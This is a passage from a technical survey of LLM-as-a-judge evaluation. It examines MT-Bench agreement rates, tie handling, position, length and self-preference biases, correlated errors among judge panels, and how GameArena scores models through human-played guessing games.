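These figures are for GPT-4 comparing two answers. When it scored each answer separately and the researchers compared the scores, its first-turn agreement with people was the same with ties excluded (85%) but lower with ties included (60%). Whole-number scores are often equal, so this method produces many ties.

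GPT-4 therefore agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The data are too weak to conclude that it did so more often. Its four-point lead on the first turn would have a standard error of about two points if all the votes were independent, and the true standard error is probably larger because the same people voted many times. On the second turn, with ties included, people were one point ahead.

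### What happens to the ties

The best-known result, more than 80% agreement, leaves out every comparison in which either side declared a tie. For two human raters on the first turn, that removes 242 of 721 pairs of votes, and the 81% rests on the other 479. The published percentages and counts also show, to within about a point, how all the first-turn votes divide:

| Outcome | Two human raters | GPT-4 and a human rater |
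|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 54% | 54% |
| Both say tie | 9% | 12% |
| One says tie, the other picks a winner | 24% | 24% |
| Opposite winners | 13% | 10% |

The two columns are very similar, which supports Zheng and colleagues' claim. But the table also shows that most disagreements were about whether either answer was better. Leaving out ties removes these disagreements, along with many of the comparisons in which the answers were close. Some of GPT-4's ties are also not judgments that the answers were equal, but cases where its verdict changed when their order changed.

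Zheng and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how often any judge could agree with a single rater. A judge that always sided with the majority of raters would agree 81% of the time with ties included and 90% with ties excluded. GPT-4 fell short of this limit by 15 percentage points with ties and 5 without. The limit is somewhat inflated because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority.

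GPT-4 agreed with the human majority 67% of the time with ties included and 85% without, almost the same as its agreement with individuals. The figures for the majority should have been higher if GPT-4 were especially good at finding the majority view. However, the counts imply an average of only about 1.6 human votes per comparison, so the "majority" was often a single person.

### Easy matches and close contests

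Agreement also rose with the difference between the two models' win rates. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, it was about 70% for evenly matched models and nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs.

One reason is that a large difference in quality is easy to see. GPT-4's verdict stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped in 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, but in only 67.5% of those between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. Another reason is that judges tend to agree on unequal matches even if they don't look closely at the answers. As in the calculation for Arena's voters, two judges who each independently choose the stronger model 95% of the time agree on about 91% of questions, while two who choose it 60% of the time agree on only 52%.

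Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, later reanalyzed the MT-Bench comparisons with at least three human votes and added Claude 3 Sonnet as a judge. In an extreme example, the human raters were unanimous in 26 comparisons between Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5, and they chose GPT-3.5 in 92% of them. Sonnet chose GPT-3.5 every time, so it agreed with the raters 92% of the time, which a program could have done by reading only the models' names.

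This agreement can look good or poor depending on how one corrects for chance. Randolph's kappa, which treats all the options as equally likely, is 0.85, but Krippendorff's alpha, which estimates chance from how often judges actually chose each option, is −0.02. The correction in the table of agreement rates above also treats the options as equally likely. That is reasonable for all the models together if their order is random, but it overstates a judge's agreement beyond chance when one model nearly always wins.

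The average of 85% therefore partly reflects the choice of six models, which ranged in ability from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. For two leading chatbots, agreement is likely to be closer to 70%, or 0.40 after correction for chance. GPT-4 still got useful information from the answers in these contests, but much less than the average suggests.

Suppose people prefer model X to model Y 55% of the time, and GPT-4 reverses 30% of their verdicts, regardless of which model they chose. GPT-4 would then pick X 52% of the time ($0.55 \times 0.7 + 0.45 \times 0.3$). With 160 verdicts, the standard error is about 4 points, so MT-Bench would probably not detect the difference between the models.

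Errors that hurt one model more than the other can reverse their ranking. If GPT-4 reverses 40% of the verdicts for X but only 18% of those for Y, its overall agreement with people is still about 70%, yet Y now wins 59% of the comparisons even though people preferred X. The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether a judge's errors have reversed the ranking or only narrowed the gap.

In Elangovan and colleagues' results, the model judge that agreed more often with human raters gave a less accurate win rate. In 38 comparisons between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the majority of raters preferred GPT-4's answer 53% of the time. GPT-4 as judge preferred it 74% of the time, and Sonnet 45%. Yet GPT-4 agreed with the majority on 61% of the individual comparisons, and Sonnet on only 50%. With so few comparisons these figures are rough, and GPT-4 may have favored its own answers. Still, anyone who uses a judge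 to rank models should check its win rates as well as its agreement with human raters.

### When raters saw GPT-4's verdict

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could persuade people. Whenever a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, the website showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. The rater could then call the judgment reasonable but keep the vote, call it reasonable and ask to change the vote, or call it wrong. Raters found GPT-4's judgment reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

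If the changed votes went into the data, they raised the agreement that the study was meant to measure. The paper's appendix describes the buttons but not which vote counted. The published data don't show this either, because they list one winner for each vote and don't mark revisions.

The possible effect is large. In the worst case, 34% of all initial disagreements became agreements. If $x$ is the original agreement with ties, then

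$$x + 0.34(1 - x) = 0.66$$

and $x$ is only about 48%. Agreement between people would also have been lower at first, since GPT-4 would have drawn them toward the same verdicts. There is no evidence that the researchers counted votes this way, but a single sentence in the paper could have ruled it out.

Even if the researchers kept only the original votes, a rater who had read several of GPT-4's explanations may have started judging later answers by similar standards. People who see a machine's answer before forming their own opinion tend to anchor on it, according to the University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*. MT-Bench's raters at least voted on each pair of answers before seeing GPT-4's verdict on it.

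Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's judgments may help people judge better. That is plausible, for example when a rater has overlooked part of the question, but the experiment had no control group. Raters might have changed just as many votes after reading another student's explanation or a fluent defense of the wrong answer.

### Can the judge replace the raters?

Zheng and colleagues concluded from the agreement rates that strong LLM judges are a promising alternative to human evaluation, which they still called the gold standard. If GPT-4 differs from a rater no more than another rater would, adding its verdict seems as good as adding another person's.

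Elangovan and colleagues object that uncertain human verdicts can make a judge look better than it is. When two people choose opposite answers, their agreement is 0%, but a coin toss will always agree with one of them. On a test with many such cases, even a random judge can seem to match people well.

That can't explain the MT-Bench result as a whole, because random choices would have agreed with raters only a third of the time when ties are included. The uncertainty matters more when the comparisons are grouped by how much people agreed. The table combines results for three pairs of models: Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

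| Human votes | Comparisons | GPT-4 matched the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 51 | 40 (78%) |
| Split, with 60% to 80% for the majority | 59 | 39 (66%) |

Elangovan and colleagues emphasize that GPT-4 falls well short of people on the unanimous comparisons. But people agree perfectly there because the researchers selected those comparisons for unanimity. A newly hired rater would also sometimes disagree with a unanimous group, and would do better than the existing raters on the comparisons selected for disagreement. The result is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 doesn't simply reproduce the majority view, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 is worse than an additional human rater.

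*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) addresses that question more directly. The test leaves out one human rater at a time and checks whether the model's verdicts or that person's agree better with those of the remaining raters. It allows the model to do slightly worse because a model is cheaper. The margin against experts is 20 percentage points, and the data must show with statistical confidence that the gap is no larger. To qualify as a replacement, the model must pass against at least half of the raters.

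On a sample of 120 MT-Bench comparisons judged by three experts, none of six models passed against any of the experts. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, agreed with the majority of experts 68% of the time. When the researchers drew repeated samples of 100 comparisons and told GPT-4o to reason step by step, it passed against 40% of the experts on average, still less than half.

These failures mean that the data didn't justify replacing people with a model, but they don't show that people were better. Each comparison had only about two human verdicts, so leaving out one expert usually left just one other person to compare with. The six models also didn't include the original GPT-4. Still, the burden of proof rightly falls on whoever wants to replace people to show that the model is good enough.

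*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) adapts the test to work even when different people rate different items. It takes three human verdicts on each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much the agreement within the group changes. The model passes if the test shows, with statistical confidence, that disagreement grows by no more than 10%.

They tested 18 models on 20 collections of human ratings, which did not include MT-Bench. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and collection, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 collections with at least one prompt. On MultiPref, a set of pairwise preferences, putting Gemini into the group raised the chance-corrected agreement from 0.28 to 0.33, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24.

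The images in one of the collections had known correct labels, so the test's results could be checked against them. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test can therefore identify a good replacement for people, at least for labeling images. But Omar and colleagues recommend against using it when people hardly agree with each other, because a model that answers at random can then pass.

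Replacing one rater out of three is also much safer than replacing all of them. People's mistakes partly cancel out when many people vote, but a model tends to repeat its own. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes, and Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that models often make the same ones. They gave three inexpensive LLM judges and a classifier called Jev the same scoring criteria. When Jev was confidently wrong, 96% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its error, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent.

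On criteria with several levels, such as a scale from poor to excellent, the judges also agreed more with one another than with people. This may be partly because most of the judges were stricter, giving lower marks than the human raters did. Strictness doesn't affect a pairwise comparison if the judge is equally strict with both answers, but it directly affects MT-Bench's usual score, which is an average of marks.

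## Where model judges go wrong

An overall agreement rate shows how often an LLM judge differs from human raters, but not why. To find a cause, researchers change one feature that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers, and ask the judge again. Zheng and colleagues ran several such tests in 2023. The strongest models of 2026 no longer make some of the mistakes those tests revealed, but others have persisted or changed form.

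### The order of the answers

Position bias is a tendency to favor an answer because of its place in the prompt. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question of MT-Bench twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favored whichever answer came first | Favored whichever came second |
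|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

The rest are unusable replies. Claude-v1's share of stable verdicts rose to 56.2% when the researchers renamed the assistants, so part of its preference was for the name "Assistant A".

This test was deliberately hard, because when two answers are equally good, neither verdict is wrong and even a slight bias toward the answer shown first can decide the result. GPT-4 was much more consistent when one answer was clearly better.

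MT-Bench judges each pair of answers twice, swapping their order, and counts a changed verdict as a tie, which doubles the number of calls. Randomizing the order is cheaper and favors neither model over many comparisons, although any single verdict may still depend on position. Zheng and colleagues also put three sample judgments in the prompt. This raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but each call cost four times as much, and they couldn't tell whether the samples had introduced new biases.

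Swapping the answers shows which verdicts depend on order, but the others can still be wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested four small judges with public weights. Depending on the judge, swapping changed 17% to 38% of verdicts on answers from MT-Bench and 32% to 50% on harder pairs with a known correct answer. On the harder pairs, verdicts that changed had originally been right about half the time (47% to 51%), so counting them as ties loses little information. Verdicts that stayed the same were right only 60% to 69% of the time.

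The same study found that a simple classifier could use a judge's internal activity before its first verdict to partly predict whether a swap would change that verdict. This might eventually make some of the second calls unnecessary, but only for models whose internal activity is accessible.

Larger judges have improved. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reran an established set of bias tests on five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They separated the effect of each change from ordinary variation between runs. If $C$ is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge gets an identical prompt again, and $R$ is the share that stay the same after the change, then the effect of the change is

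$$E = C - R$$

If a judge repeats 98% of its verdicts on identical prompts but only 90% when the two answers are swapped, the effect of the swap is 8 percentage points. Lukassen and colleagues call a judge biased only if this effect is reliably above 5 points. By this measure, swapping the answers hardly affected the 2026 judges. But each of the 439 pairs in this test had a preferred and a rejected answer, so the two answers were probably easier to tell apart than those in the near-identical pairs from 2023.

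Order still matters in some other tasks. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models decided legal disputes after reading arguments that two other models wrote for the opposing parties. Reversing the order of the parties changed many individual decisions. Gemini 3 Pro tended to favor the first party and Claude Haiku 4.5 the second, but a constant preference for one position didn't explain all the changes. A judge that passes a swap test on chatbot answers therefore needs a separate swap test on long, opposing arguments.

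### Length and padding

Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges reward length for its own sake by padding 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the new version before the original, so a five-point list became a ten-point list that made every point twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 in only two (8.7%). All three judges called a tie when the two answers were identical, so their errors came from failing to recognize repetition in different words.

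Recent judges can make the opposite error and penalize length. Padding the worse answer doesn't reveal this bias, so Lukassen and colleagues also padded the better answer. All five of the 2026 judges then switched to favoring the other answer in some cases. This isn't always a mistake, since padding makes an answer worse to read and the other answer was equally correct, only less clear. But the prompt had told the judges to ignore length, so such an instruction is not enough to remove the influence of length.

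Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared how people and LLM judges rate verbosity. Three LLM judges rated 2,500 replies from 25 models, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The judges' average verbosity rating for each model correlated at 0.87 with the average word count of its replies, compared with 0.44 for the human raters. Verbosity here meant unrequested extras such as disclaimers, long introductions and offers of further help, so the judges may have used length as a proxy.

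The difference between 0.87 and 0.44 probably exaggerates the contrast. Each model's human score came from a few dozen ratings, and when Contreras split these ratings randomly in half, the two halves gave quite different results. The estimated reliability of the human scores was 0.31, which limits their correlation with any other measure to about $\sqrt{0.31}$, or 0.56. Dividing 0.44 by 0.56 gives about 0.79, so with enough ratings, people's scores might also have followed length closely. The study also measured only whether raters noticed verbosity, not whether they rewarded it.

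One remedy is to estimate the effect of length and subtract it, as Arena does with human votes, but this carries the same risk of removing credit for useful detail. Another is to train the judge to disregard such features. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained models on examples in which the order, length or format of the answers changed but the right verdict didn't. Its largest model agreed with human labels on 76.8% of one test set, up from 69.6% before training. Without the stage that targeted these biases, agreement was still 75.7%, so most of the gain came from other parts of the training. Like Arena's corrections, such training covers only the features that someone has thought of.

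### Wrong answers accepted as right

As the fruit-price puzzle showed, a judge can accept a wrong answer to a question it can solve on its own. Zheng and colleagues tested this with ten mathematics questions, each answered by LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, making 20 judgments in total. With the default prompt, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of them. That number fell to 6 when GPT-4 was asked to reason step by step, and to 3 when it was given a reference answer.

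The chatbots' wrong answers seem to have misled GPT-4. Their mistakes can't affect a reference answer written beforehand, which may explain why reference answers helped most. With only ten questions, though, the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance. Reference answers work only for questions with a definite solution. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 wrote them itself, so a mistake in a reference could lead it to reject a correct answer.

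Judging is harder still when the judge can't reliably solve the question itself. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from such questions. They had GPT-4o answer difficult problems several times each and kept only the problems with at least one right and one wrong answer. The 350 resulting pairs cover general knowledge (154), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and programming (42). Because one model wrote both answers in each pair, the judge can't simply pick the better model's style.

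The judge sees every pair of answers in both orders. It gets credit if it chooses the correct answer both times, or once with a tie in the other order. A judge that guesses but keeps the same choice in both orders will score about 50%, while one that guesses again each time and never declares a tie will score about 25%. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing.

Shaik and colleagues took their harder pairs from an enlarged JudgeBench collection. Their four small judges kept the same verdict on 50% to 69% of these pairs, and 60% to 69% of those verdicts were right. Under JudgeBench's scoring rule, the judges would score between about 30% and 47%. The results are from 2026, but the judges had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

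GPT-4o's result shows the limits of one 2024 model and can't be generalized to all LLM judges. Tan and colleagues reason that a model that can't consistently solve a problem will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. By the same logic, a stronger model that reliably solves the JudgeBench problems should judge them easily. Repeating the procedure with a newer model and harder problems would give a harder test, as long as a program can still check the answers. The pairs may also be unusually difficult for the model that wrote the answers, which would put it at a disadvantage against other judges.

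More human raters wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. Tan and colleagues argue that people with little time also make mistakes on difficult proofs and programs, and may choose the answer that is longer or sounds more plausible. If so, a model judge could agree closely with people and still be wrong. When a program can test the code or check the final number, its result is better evidence than a person's or a model's judgment.

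### The judge's own work

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human raters did. For Claude-v1 the difference was 25%, and GPT-3.5 didn't favor its own answers. They drew no firm conclusion about whether models favor their own answers, because they had little data and the judges also favored some other models. A strong model may also rate its own answers highly because they are good.

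Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated these explanations with a task that required no writing. They gave ten models the same list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as characters, settings and events. Each model picked the 20 most useful for a story, and did this 30 times. All ten models then rated the 300 selections from 1 to 7, without being told which model had made each one. Since the selections contained no new text, the judges couldn't recognize their own prose. The models' choices still differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which one had made a selection about half the time, compared with a tenth by chance.

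Two analyses found no significant preference among the judges for their own selections. The first excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, it found an average preference of 0.003 points. The second kept all ten judges and let the effect vary between them. Seven of the ten did give their own selections higher average ratings. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but most of the other judges also rated its selections highly. Grok 4.3 and a smaller Qwen model rated their own selections significantly lower than others'.

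Labels had a much clearer effect. In a second experiment, the researchers told each judge that a selection was either its own or another language model's, and this was false half the time. Selections averaged about 4.9 with the "own" label and 4.5 with the "other" label, no matter which model had made them. All ten judges rated selections higher when told the work was theirs. Compared with the ratings from the first experiment, the "own" label raised scores and the "other" label lowered them.

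Hiding the author's name is therefore a simple and useful precaution. It may not be enough for ordinary chatbot answers, because judges might still recognize their style, which the experiment deliberately removed. The effect of naming the author may also depend on the type of label and judgment. Model names didn't sway any of the five 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested, but those judges were comparing two answers and had been told to ignore the names.

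In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people complete three ordinary chatbot tasks with GPT or Claude models, then used GPT-5 to grade the results from 1 to 5. In a sample that people also graded, GPT-5's marks were higher than the human marks by 0.33 points for work done with GPT models and by 0.15 points for work done with Claude. A preference for its own model family would produce this pattern, but the difference between the two gaps was small enough to be chance.

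### Errors that a panel can't average away

Taking a majority vote among several judges can reduce the effect of one judge's quirks. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong in only about 10% of cases when their errors are independent, but still in 20% when all three are wrong on the same questions.

The same applies to average scores. Suppose each of $m$ judges has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is $c$. The variance of the panel's error is then

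$$\sigma^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{m}\right)$$

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the scores of three judges reduces the error variance by a third, but adding more judges can never reduce it by more than half. If all the judges are too generous by the same amount, averaging doesn't reduce that error.

Rao and Callison-Burch found that LLM judges repeated nearly all of another model's most confident errors. Panels that combined several judges' verdicts were not reliably better than the most accurate single judge, even when they used each company's more expensive model. Rao and Callison-Burch cite earlier work on more than 350 models, which found that larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

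Judges can therefore agree closely with each other for the wrong reasons. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had three people and five LLM judges score each of 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between two scorers of each kind.

| What they scored | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
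|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, the model judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the level among people. The judges seem to have shared a standard that people didn't, and adding more judges to a panel moved its average toward that standard rather than toward the human scores. On task quality, which had requirements that raters could check, the judges' agreement with people reached 88% of the human level. The five judges included older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones.

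Contreras found another possible sign of a shared standard. The 25 models answered a questionnaire about their responsiveness, meaning how well they adapted to users and engaged with them. Their answers had a correlation of 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings of their replies, but only 0.18 with people's ratings. A team that checked the questionnaire only against LLM judges would have thought it worked well. The finding comes from one of many statistical tests and was close to the usual threshold for significance, so it needs repeating.

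Finding an error that all the model judges make requires outside evidence, such as a program's check of the answers or a sample of human verdicts. Choosing judges from different companies, swapping the order of the answers and measuring agreement between judges don't expose such an error.

### Comparing judges with people fairly

Many studies ask whether a judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. The comparison is often uneven, because researchers compare the judge with the average of several people, whose quirks partly cancel out, but compare each person with only one other. If $r$ is the judge's average correlation with one person and $h$ is the average correlation between two people, the judge's correlation with the average of $k$ people is approximately

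$$r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)h}}$$

For task quality in the Indian-language study, $r$ is 0.418 and $h$ is 0.474. With three people, the formula gives 0.519, which matches the figure Mukherjee and colleagues measured. Comparing 0.519 with 0.474 would make the judges appear to do better than people, although they agreed less well with any one person (0.418) than people did with each other.

Morabito and colleagues made the uneven comparison when they checked GPT-5's grades. Three people graded 54 pieces of work from each task. Averaged over the tasks, GPT-5's correlation with the mean human grade was 0.301, and the correlation between two people was 0.298, so the researchers concluded that GPT-5 did about as well as a person. The middle column below shows GPT-5's estimated correlation with one person, calculated by using the formula in reverse.

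| Task | GPT-5 and the average of three people | GPT-5 and one person (estimate) | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create an image that matches a target | 0.575 | 0.44 | 0.387 |
| Write a message applying for a sales job | 0.171 | 0.12 | 0.280 |
| Invent funny phrases from sets of letters | 0.156 | 0.11 | 0.226 |

GPT-5 agreed well with human raters on the task that had a target image to compare with. On the other two tasks, it agreed with a person less than half as well as two people agreed with each other. These are rough estimates from small samples, but there was clearly a large difference between tasks that the overall average did not show.

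The same problem affects some favorable results. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a judge's scores correlated at 0.715 with the average of 16 experts, well above the correlation between experts. But if two experts typically correlated at 0.54, one more expert of the same quality would also correlate at about 0.715 with that average. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that well-prompted judges match or exceed agreement between people even on subjective questions. But for MT-Bench, one of its main examples, it cites agreement with a human consensus, a comparison that favors the judge.

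Low correlations with human scores can be misleading too. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three people and three LLM judges assess legal reasoning about human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the LLM judges agreed with each other much more (an alpha of 0.41) than the people did (0.09), and each LLM judge had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average human score. The study takes this as a sign that the LLM judges followed a pattern of their own. But the three people agreed so little that their average score is mostly noise. Even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.5 with it, so the human scores can't settle whether the LLM judges were good or bad.

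Ties also make agreement rates harder to interpret. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research proposals gave the same verdict 44% of the time, a model judge and a person about 64%, and two model judges 82%. People and judges chose opposite winners in at most 10% of cases, and most of the disagreement was about whether to call a tie. The judges also had an advantage because the researchers combined each one's verdicts from both orders of the proposals.

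### Which tasks suit a model judge

The clearest recent success is a judge that plays video games. *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced PlaytestArena, which tests how well models write 200 small browser games. For each game, human experts listed things a player should be able to see, such as enemies moving toward the player. GPT-5.5 opens the finished game, plays it with the mouse and keyboard, and marks each item as passed or failed. A game's score is the share of its items that it passes, and the 200 games have 1,548 items in total.

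GPT-5.5 agreed with human raters on 87.9% of items (kappa 0.66), and human raters agreed with each other on 91.4% (kappa 0.68). The kappas are closer together than the percentages because kappa corrects for chance agreement, which works out to about 64% between GPT-5.5 and a person and about 73% between two people. For whole-game scores, the rank correlation was 0.89 between GPT-5.5 and people and 0.92 between people.

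Two other judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, ranked the three methods of writing games in the same order as GPT-5.5, so the ranking is probably not due to one judge's quirks. However, the methods were easy to rank because their average scores were far apart (30%, 52% and 67%). A judge's playing ability could also limit its accuracy, because it can't check what happens in a last level it never reaches. On a separate set of games, the related model GPT-5.4 completed 82% of levels within 20 attempts, while people completed 92%.

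The results were similar in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), where judges and five experts assessed scientific laws that models had proposed. Kappa for a law's validity was 0.82 between the judge and the experts' combined verdict, and 0.82 to 0.91 between pairs of experts. The combined verdict was again easier to match than individual experts' verdicts, but the judge also agreed well with each expert, with kappas from 0.66 to 0.88 across the scores.

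In these successful cases, the judge had to decide whether something specific was true and had the evidence in front of it. The contrast also appears within single studies. In the human rights study, the judges matched people's labels almost perfectly (96% to 98%) on whether something occurred in the text, but not on how comprehensive the reasoning was. GPT-5 graded images well against a target but couldn't predict which phrases people would find funny.

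Agreement between people is a useful but weaker warning sign. In the Indian-language study, people agreed with each other only moderately more on task quality (0.474) than on linguistic acceptability (0.357), but the judges' agreement with people was twice as high on task quality (0.418) as on linguistic acceptability (0.207). People can agree on a criterion that still depends on knowledge or experience the judges lack. JudgeBench adds another requirement. Even when a question has one correct answer, the judge must be able to work it out.

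Breaking a broad judgment into specific checks can make a judge more reliable, but it also changes what the test measures. A game can pass every item on PlaytestArena's list and still be boring, so designers who want to know whether people enjoy it still have to ask them.

### The same mistake every time

Repeating a judgment is the easiest way to check a judge, but it only detects errors that vary from run to run. When Shaik and colleagues sent their four small judges the same 100 prompts twice, none of the verdicts changed. When they swapped the order of the answers, between 19 and 47 changed. The judges always chose the most probable next word, so repeating a prompt reproduced both the verdict and any effect the order had on it.

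Most judges run with some randomness, which can be measured by repeating the same comparison. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of good, closely matched answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. The order of the answers also varied at random, so some of this was probably position bias. Reproducing the majority verdict with 95% probability took 11 runs on average. Three would be enough if the judge went against its majority equally often on every pair, but the variation was concentrated in a few pairs on which its verdicts were almost evenly split.

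One model judge can be more consistent than another yet agree less with human ratings. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judges scored each answer three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score every time for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%. Yet LLaMA's scores matched human ratings less well overall. In mathematics, their correlation with human ratings was 0.03, compared with 0.51 for Qwen's.

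Newer judges called decision models have the same problem. These are classifiers, such as Jev, that return a probability for each permitted verdict and don't write any text. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of them and found them more consistent than the LLM judges of 2026 and 37 times cheaper. But every one was biased in at least three of twelve tests, and all eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. Emotional language affected them most. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

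A good judge must also change its verdict when the answers change in a way that matters. One of the twelve tests breaks the reasoning in the better answer but keeps its final result, which makes the other answer better. A judge that checks only the final result will keep its old verdict, no matter how many times the researchers ask.

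## GameArena: people play, the result of the game is the score

In GameArena, a person plays a guessing game against the model. The main score is how often the model wins, and nobody grades its answers. Hu and colleagues designed GameArena to avoid contamination and the influence of style on people's votes. Each of the three games is meant to test a particular kind of reasoning.

### One session of each game

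Akinator takes its name from a website that plays Twenty Questions. The player thinks of an object, and the model has up to 20 turns to identify it. The player can answer yes, no, probably yes, probably no or don't know. A wrong guess uses up a turn but doesn't end the game.

In one session, the player told Gemini 1.5 Pro that the object fit in the hand, weighed more than a book, probably wasn't metal and probably needed electricity. Further answers ruled out kitchen appliances, game consoles and anything with a screen. By question 13, the answers had narrowed the object to a stringed instrument that people don't usually play with a bow. Question 14 was whether it was a guitar, and on turn 15 the model guessed an electric guitar. The player confirmed the guess, so the model won.

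In Taboo, the system gives the player a secret word, and the player has five questions to make the model say it but can't use the word. The player and the model are opponents here, whereas in clembench's version, described earlier, the two sides work together. A keyword monitor checks whether the player has broken the rules or the model has said the word. A model that says the word can still win by guessing which word was the secret one.

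One player asked Llama 3.1 for islands around Australia, then for an island around New Zealand starting with S. The player next asked which ethnicity has the highest obesity rate, and Llama's answer mentioned Samoa. A message then told Llama that its last reply contained the secret word. Llama guessed "Samoa" and won.

In Bluffing, the player makes a true or false statement and tries to convince the model that it is true. The model asks up to five questions and gives its verdict, and the player then reports whether the statement was true. In one session, a player told Claude 3.5 Sonnet that they taught at a middle school. They said their favorite topic was precalculus, which American schools usually teach to older students. Their other answers were general ones about drawing graphs on the board, giving quizzes and offering free tutoring after school. Claude decided that the statement was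 true, but the published session doesn't show whether Claude was right.

### Replaying the games to collect guesses

A win or a loss shows little about how the model reached it, so Hu and colleagues reviewed each game afterwards. For each round, they restored the original instructions, settings and conversation up to that point, then asked the model for a ranked list of likely answers, usually 5 to 16. For Bluffing, the model chose one of five verdicts: true, possibly true, unknown, possibly false or false.

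For Akinator and Taboo, the main measure from this second stage is the recall rate, the share of the lists that contain the secret:

$$\text{recall rate} = \frac{\text{lists that contain the secret}}{\text{all lists in the session}}$$

In the guitar session, "electric guitar" first appeared after question 4. It dropped out when Gemini listed only kitchen appliances, then came and went until question 9, after which it stayed. It was on 9 of the 15 lists, a recall rate of 60%. Gemini averaged only 20% in Akinator, so this game was unusually successful. The scorer must also decide what counts as a match. For example, Llama's last list in the Samoa session began with "Samoan" but didn't include "Samoa".

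The disparity ratio measures how evenly an Akinator question divides the previous list. If the answer would be yes for $n_{\text{yes}}$ of the $n$ listed objects and no for $n_{\text{no}}$, then

$$\text{disparity ratio} = \frac{|n_{\text{yes}} - n_{\text{no}}|}{n}$$

An even split gives 0, the best score, because either answer eliminates half the list. When Gemini asked whether the object was a musical instrument, four of the ten objects on its list were instruments, so the ratio was $|4-6|/10$, or 0.2.

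This measure can penalize a good question when the list is poor. After question 5, all 12 objects on Gemini's list were electric cooking appliances. Gemini then asked whether the object was a kitchen appliance. If all 12 count as kitchen appliances, this question gets the worst possible ratio, 1, but the player's "no" was very useful because it showed that the whole list was wrong.

For Bluffing, the hopping penalty measures how much the verdict moves between rounds. If $v_1, v_2, \dots, v_N$ are the verdicts in a game of $N$ rounds, numbered from 1 for true to 5 for false, the penalty is the average size of the change from one round to the next:

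$$\text{hopping penalty} = \frac{|v_2 - v_1| + |v_3 - v_2| + \dots + |v_N - v_{N-1}|}{N-1}$$

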